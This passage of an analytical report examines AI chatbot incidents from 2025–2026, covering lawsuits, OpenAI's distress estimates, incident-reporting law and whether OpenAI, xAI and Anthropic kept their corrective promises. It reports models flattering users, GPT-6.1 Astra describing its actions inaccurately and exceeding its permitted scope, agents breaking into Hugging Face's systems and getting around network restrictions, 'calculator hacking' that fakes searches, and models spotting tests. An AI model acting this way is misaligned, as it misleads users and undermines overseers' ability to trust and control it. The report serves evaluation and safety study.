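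- On the same day, four private plaintiffs, including Habib's parents, filed suits that their lawyers expected to join the San Francisco proceeding. In one, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. North Carolina prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.
- Another 41 suits, in a federal court in California, concern a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which the attacker killed eight people. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have warned the police after its safety system flagged the attacker's account.

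The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. The Tumbler Ridge attack alone led to 41, but there would be none for a victim whose family never saw the chat history. Lawyers also look for serious injuries, so if thousands of people received bad advice about a marriage or a job, hardly any of them would appear in the count.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case, it argued that, to the extent that any cause could be identified, Adam's injuries resulted from his "misuse" or unauthorized use of ChatGPT. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing in part that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service rather than a tangible product. If courts accepted this argument, product-defect claims would become much harder to bring, however bad a particular version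 of ChatGPT had been.

On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The claims about what GPT-4o did to particular people are therefore allegations, although some rest on transcripts that a court can examine.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

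OpenAI published its own figures on October 27, 2025, almost six months after the postmortem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three conditions in a given week. The Decoder converted the shares into people, using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
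|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million (if the groups overlap completely) and nearly 3 million (if they do not overlap at all).

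To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and had outside mental health experts review them. It then looked for matching conversations in recent ChatGPT traffic. It calls the results initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

The main difficulty is that even a small rate of false alarms can swamp a rare condition. Suppose that the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is 0.025%, and that OpenAI's detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag

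0.025% × 0.80 + 99.975% × 0.0005 ≈ 0.07%

of users, exactly the published figure. Fewer than a third of the flags would be correct, and the true number would be 200,000 people instead of 560,000. The error could also go the other way. A detector with no false alarms that missed half the real cases would report 0.07% when the true share was 0.14%. OpenAI says it had to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, but it does not give its error rates.

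Even with perfect detection, these figures would not measure the harm ChatGPT causes. They include someone who arrives in a manic state and receives sensible advice, but omit someone whom flattery persuades to make a ruinous investment. They also omit two of the faults that OpenAI admitted in the April update, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions, unless the user also shows signs from one of the three categories.

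The figures also date from after GPT-5's release. To study the April update, OpenAI could apply the same detector to stored conversations from the weeks before, during and after it. The user population would hardly change, and the detector's errors would be similar in each period. If signs of psychosis rose during the update and fell after the rollback, that would be fairly strong evidence that the update worsened users' mental health. At a base rate of 0.07%, a 10% relative increase would be statistically significant with about 1.2 million users from each period, a small fraction of ChatGPT's total. The October post reports no such comparison.

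To compare how its models answer people in distress, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o on psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. This comparison is closer to what an incident report needs because it measures the model's answers instead of the user's condition. The experts agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of judgments, so such answers can be graded, though with many disagreements. But OpenAI gives only the relative reductions. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 80% undesired answers to about 49%, or from 10% to about 6%. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations on purpose, so the results cannot be multiplied by the number of users to estimate injuries.

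### Grok's scale and the response of governments

Grok's replies on X are public, so outsiders can estimate how many people might have seen a failure. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) reports more than 7.1 million posts prompting Grok for a reply during the last seven days of August 2025. Over three months, Grok answered about 62% of such requests. At these rates, it would write about 26,000 replies an hour, or roughly 420,000 in the 16 hours that xAI said the July failure lasted.

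If only 0.09% of the replies had been toxic, the minimum rate that Migliarini and colleagues found over seven months, there would have been nearly 380 toxic replies, and at 1% about 4,200. Neither figure is an estimate of the actual number, because the rate on July 8 is unknown and was probably higher than usual, while traffic may have been lower, since xAI did not open the feature to all X users until early August.

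The number of replies would still be a poor measure of how many people saw them. Mei and colleagues checked a sample of Grok's replies again after 48 hours and found that half had received 20 or fewer views. The worst replies in July reached far more people, partly through screenshots on other sites. Some readers were also the targets of the abuse, and one reply that singles out a person by a Jewish surname may do more damage than a hundred obscene jokes. A useful severity report would therefore give the number of hateful replies, the views they received before deletion and how many attacked an identifiable person, all of which xAI should have had in its data.

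Governments reacted to the content without such figures. On July 9, 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission for offensive remarks about Polish politicians. US lawmakers sent xAI questions about its testing. In November, prosecutors in Paris added Grok's statements denying the Holocaust to an existing investigation of X. Those statements appeared months after the 16 hours in July, so Grok's trouble with this subject, like ChatGPT's with vulnerable users, extended beyond the incident its developer had described. The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok in January 2026, mainly over a different failure, sexualized images.

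### Whether a developer would have to report such a failure

Legal duties to report AI incidents depend on how the law defines an incident. California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
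- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The list does not include flattery, and fifty suicides after fifty separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident.

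The other categories fit no better. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o at any time, so it had not lost control of the model in any ordinary sense. The unauthorized change at xAI in May 2025 comes closest to the first category, but the employee changed a prompt, not the weights, and nobody reported a bodily injury. Even if SB 53 had been in force, none of the behavior failures at OpenAI or xAI in 2025 would clearly have required a report.

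The European Union's definition is broader. Under its AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes that include death, serious harm to a person's health, and the infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report relevant information about such incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI signed, includes serious harm to mental health.

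A suicide that a chatbot had encouraged could therefore qualify, and so might hateful posts that broke EU law on discrimination. For the April update to qualify, someone would have to connect its sycophancy to an injury, and the company is usually the first to judge whether that connection exists. OpenAI disputes in court that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, which gives it a reason to be cautious about telling a regulator that the chatbot led, even indirectly, to a similar death. The duty took effect only in August 2025, after both the April update and Grok's July posts.

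In a December 2025 letter, dozens of US attorneys general asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, to handle "sycophantic and delusional outputs" much as they handle data breaches. The companies would publish timelines for detection and response, and directly notify users who had been exposed to potentially harmful outputs. The trigger would be what the chatbot produced, so the request would cover the April update without proof that anyone had been injured. Researchers at Georgetown Law had asked in July whether OpenAI had told affected users that the model had been validating their doubts and fueling their anger, and the request for direct notification addresses that question. But the letter does not by itself create a legal duty.

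A notice of this kind would be difficult to target. Almost everyone who used ChatGPT that weekend was exposed to the update, and a warning to hundreds of millions of people would mean little to the few who had acted on ChatGPT's praise. To find those few, OpenAI would have needed the kind of detector it described in October, adapted to recognize harmful agreement as well as distress. The detector's errors would matter less here than in an estimate of prevalence, because a false alarm would only send one user an unnecessary message advising them to reconsider what ChatGPT had told them.

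## Whether the promised changes worked

Unlike the corrective actions in Google's sample postmortem, the promises that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic published have no named owners or bug numbers, so outsiders have to judge them by later releases and failures.

| Developer and date | Promise | Evidence that it acted | What bears on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2, 2025 | Block launches over bad behavior | Blocking alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra | Released GPT-5.1 Instant despite a slight regression; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
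| OpenAI | Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 | Less sycophancy than in GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | Give hands-on testing more weight | Not visible from outside | GPT-5.2 Instant's overbearing tone reached users |
| OpenAI | Add an opt-in alpha test "in some cases" | Hard to check, since OpenAI did not say which cases | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Announce even subtle updates | Public posts on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant | An accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time lasted 25 days |
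| xAI, May 15, 2025 | Publish Grok's prompts | Published them from May | July's harmful instructions included an unpublished line |
| xAI | Stop unreviewed prompt changes | Unspecified checks | A code update restored old instructions in July |
| xAI | Monitor Grok around the clock | No details in the promise | July's failure lasted 16 hours |
| Anthropic, April 23, 2026 | Test every change to Claude Code's prompt, line by line | New tools for reviewing prompts | Broader tests had already exposed the faulty length limit |
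| Anthropic | Add soak periods and gradual rollouts | Announced for changes that might reduce intelligence | Overlapping changes had confused the spring investigation |

### Sycophancy scores after GPT-4o

OpenAI kept its most specific promise within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores, where lower is better, on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could provoke a bad answer. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also examined a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

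These A/B tests corrected a basic fault in the April 2025 test by measuring sycophancy directly instead of relying on users' approval. The results also suggest that the GPT-4o version OpenAI restored was a poor standard of good behavior, since its successor scored nearly three times better. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training. It had retrained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, but had addressed the problem in the restored GPT-4o partly through the system prompt.

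But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the same grader produced the published results, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader detects. Suppose 15% of GPT-4o's answers contain obvious flattery, another 5% quietly endorse a bad plan, and the grader detects only the first kind. Training that cuts obvious flattery to 5% without changing the rest would reduce the score by two-thirds but actual sycophancy only by half, from 20% to 10%. Measuring real traffic with the same grader would not reveal the difference.

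A developer can reduce this problem by testing with material it kept out of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. An attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data wrote half of the test prompts. For sycophancy, an outside test such as FIGS serves a similar purpose. GPT-6 Astra's clear lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on FIGS is better evidence of progress than a score that OpenAI may have trained the model to improve.

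OpenAI took longer to test for emotional reliance, which it was still only researching in May 2025. By November, its pre-launch safety review included tests for it and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Before adding these tests, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it says this work reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%.

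OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, though still better than the August version. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI introduced tests that simulate multi-turn conversations, which can expose problems that a single answer does not. OpenAI reports that on the multi-turn mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.832, GPT-5.2 Instant 1.000 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.985, out of a possible 1. The comparison does not include GPT-5, so we cannot tell whether GPT-5.1's weaknesses were new.

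Despite its perfect score, GPT-5.2 Instant could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*. A test that counts only unsafe answers does not penalize a model for treating an ordinary complaint as a crisis. The tone may have been an overcorrection, like the coldness that FIGS measures, or it may have been unrelated to the safety work.

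Hands-on testing should be good at catching an irritating tone. Outsiders can't tell whether the testers missed it, OpenAI judged it acceptable, or OpenAI overruled the testers. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of the update that addressed the problem, OpenAI conceded that faults of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks". It had reached much the same conclusion about GPT-4o ten months earlier.

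OpenAI has at least been more open about routine updates. It published posts about GPT-5.3 Instant and a later update to the default model, adding a dated note to the latter when personalization changes reached free users in June 2026. But a promise to announce changes cannot cover accidental ones, such as the cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI's clearest case of blocking a launch over behavior came almost 17 months after it promised to block such launches. On September 28, 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking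 back.

The model had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete), according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The improvement and the fault may have had the same source, since a model that keeps going until a task is finished is less likely to stop and ask for permission.

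OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025 and launched an update that pleased users but behaved worse. This time it held the model back. Deception was one of the problems OpenAI had specifically promised to treat as grounds for blocking a launch.

In the 2025 decision, the evidence against the model was testers' sense that something was off, while in 2026 OpenAI had test results. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its more demanding promise, to block a launch on "qualitative signals" even when metrics looked good. OpenAI also had reasons for caution besides its earlier promises. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had recently paused much of the work on its most capable models after another agent got around network restrictions.

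Companies don't usually announce that they have rejected a candidate model, so OpenAI may have blocked other launches over behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier intervention, made before the public had the model. During limited use of a model designed for long tasks, employees observed failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built tests to check whether those failures recurred, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring limited access.

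The August delay of the original GPT-6 Astra concerned the model's capabilities rather than its behavior. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model may be able to break into computers without ever doing so unasked. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it described new alignment tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it, so behavior had become a condition even for internal use.

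OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior and to keep the same base model for later versions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it would use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior. This could preserve the model's other abilities, but a strong reward for staying within scope could make it stop too early. After each round of training, OpenAI would need to measure how often the model exceeds its scope and how often it stops too early.

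### Known habits that returned

ChatGPT's goblin metaphors persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which shows that a fault can survive a release process even after the developer has noticed it. OpenAI's sycophancy tests could not have detected the habit because they were designed for a different fault. OpenAI did not break its promise to block launches, since it had no strong reason to delay a model over harmless metaphors. But the case does show that a test added after one incident does not cover unfamiliar habits that appear later.

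*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that GPT-5.1's reasoning model began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The researchers call this "calculator hacking". It is more troubling than a goblin metaphor because it misrepresents what the model has done. The behavior was still present in GPT-5.2, in 11 of every 100,000 answers, and rose to 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4.

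In ordinary software, engineers can often fix a known bug just before the next release. A habit from training is harder to remove because the next model may already have learned it, as GPT-5.5 had by the time OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. If a developer doesn't find the cause before the next model's training starts, at least one more model will probably inherit the habit. The developer must then delay that model, retrain it or suppress the habit with a prompt. OpenAI used a prompt for the goblins, which was reasonable for a harmless fault but would be a weak remedy for flattery or deception.

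### Why xAI's promises did not prevent the July failure

After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review every change. Eight weeks later Grok made antisemitic posts, and the published prompts did not include all the instructions behind them. xAI updated the published copy by hand. An automatic record of the complete prompt sent to the model would have shown the missing instructions.

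Publishing Grok's prompts revealed the approved instruction about politically incorrect claims, and users were already complaining about Grok's new direction when the worst posts appeared, but they could not stop the change. Publication was more useful afterward, because the New York Times needed the original wording to test Grok's old prompts in an experiment that The Decoder describes.

The promise to tighten review was too narrow because it covered only employees' edits to the prompt. In July, a change to other software altered the prompt, so the review could have worked perfectly and still missed the alteration. Even a reviewer who saw the restored lines might have approved them, since nothing in them was openly antisemitic.

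xAI also promised a team that would respond, at any hour, to bad answers that its automated systems missed, VentureBeat reports. The July failure nevertheless lasted 16 hours. Grok's enormous output would not excuse this. Ten reviewers who each read one reply every ten seconds would see 3,600 an hour, or about 14% of Grok's replies at the traffic levels of late August 2025. If 1% of replies were hateful, they would find about 36 in the first hour, and even at 0.09% they would find about three. Either the monitoring did not include a random sample of this kind, or hateful replies were rare at first, or someone noticed and xAI acted slowly. The company's explanation of the incident does not settle which.

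Grok's later failures involved faults that these promises did not cover well. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors added Holocaust denial by Grok to their investigation. Grok had already failed on that subject in May. The later denial might have had a different trigger, but xAI's practice of removing particular instructions gave little assurance that the model would handle the subject well.

Reviewing prompt edits would not have addressed the sexualized images that led to the European Commission's investigation in January 2026. Such a review does not determine which pictures a chatbot should refuse to make, and a user can request a harmful picture even if no one at the company has changed anything. Of the three promises, only monitoring could have caught such images directly, and only after Grok had produced them. Preventing them would require a rule about what Grok may produce and a test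 of whether it follows the rule.

### Anthropic's promises and the faults behind them

Anthropic's corrective actions match its three Claude Code faults more closely. The company promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, and to keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effects. This directly addresses the length-limit problem, because a wider range of tests, rather than a longer trial, had exposed it.

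Anthropic also wanted changes intended for one model, such as the length limit for Opus 4.7, to apply only to that model. It added this rule to CLAUDE.md, a file of guidance for its programming agent. Guidance can help, but software that blocks instructions meant for a different model would give stronger protection.

The caching bug is a harder test of the promises. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers. This would bring employees' experience somewhat closer to customers', but engineers had missed the bug even when they tested the customers' version. Anthropic also promised to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had that access, which is encouraging, but a test on one known bug does not show how many false warnings the reviewer would produce on good code.

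Anthropic promised to gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable, with soak periods in which engineers watch a change for some time before extending it. This can limit how many people encounter a fault, but it can also make complaints harder to interpret, as the staggered changes of that spring did. Gradual rollouts will therefore help with diagnosis only if Anthropic records which changes were active in each session and compares similar sessions with and without them.

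Anthropic admitted in September 2025 that its tests had weaknesses, but they fell short again the following spring. Its new promises are more specific, but the promised changes can work only if the tests include realistic conditions such as long breaks.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Most safety tests use prompts written or chosen to be difficult. These tests can show how a model responds to difficult prompts, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative. Researchers take recent conversations, remove account details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known faults. After the launch, the researchers grade real conversations with the released model in the same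 way and compare the results with the forecast from the simulation.

Williams and colleagues tested how well replaying conversations predicts a model's behavior. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior. They compared this method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had provoked failures in the past. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the existing tests. The typical replay forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 7 or 15.

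Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests than traditional tests are. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all traditional tests. This is a considerable advantage because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with users.

Overall, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. Replaying helped mainly when behavior changed substantially, and it could still fail badly. It predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product, which better engineering might reduce.

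It also missed an increase in the category closest to GPT-4o's problems, answers that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. These occurred at a rate of 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was slightly lower, at 10.6, which would have given a developer no reason to delay the release. The actual rate was 32.1. The users may have changed as well as the model, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT between the two measurement periods and people attached to it may have brought their habits to the newer model.

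Counting known faults cannot reveal new ones, so the researchers added an automated audit that searches the simulated answers for kinds of misconduct not yet on the list. In a retrospective test on one fairly common fault, calculator hacking, they found that the audit would have detected it before GPT-5.1's launch. For GPT-5.4, they assumed that their audit of real conversations would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Under that assumption, it would almost certainly detect a fault that occurs once in 35,000 conversations, because the sample should contain about 20 cases. A fault that occurs once in ten million would probably not appear in the sample at all.

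Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, the results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a given category. OpenAI also found that these conversations provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though they predate the behavior.

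Replaying conversations would probably have caught several of the failures in 2025 and 2026, but the details of the test would have mattered:

| Failure | Would a replay have caught it? | What the test would need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Very probably | A grader for sycophancy, plus ChatGPT's prompt and memory |
| Goblin metaphors | Probably | A comparison of word use, not only a search for misconduct |
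| Grok's "white genocide" replies | Yes, if the test ran | A system that blocks untested prompts |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Probably | The complete prompt assembled by the live software |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | Partly | Evidence of how users value speed and intelligence |
| Claude Code's caching bug | Probably not | A session with an hour's break and the same cache behavior |
| Claude Code's length limit | Probably | Well over a thousand coding tasks, with results checked |

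A small test might have been enough to detect the increase in GPT-4o's flattery. If the March version had flattered people in 10% of answers and the April version in 15%, the increase would have stood out with 1,000 answers from each, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points. The grader would have judged both versions on the same conversations, without considering whether the user was pleased. But sycophancy was not among the 20 behaviors OpenAI tracked, so the published version of the method would have needed another grader. The method also simulates only one answer at a time, so it could miss flattery that becomes dangerous over many turns.

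xAI could have replayed recent public threads before its July update. If the new version would write a hateful reply in 1% of them, 300 threads would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.09%, it would take about 3,300 threads, still less than ten minutes of Grok's ordinary output. A test of the published prompt would have missed the restored instructions, however, and an optional test would not have stopped the employee who bypassed review in May.

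The grader's results also need checking before they can block a launch. When GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on a test for hateful content, OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. An automatic block would have held back the model over permitted translations.
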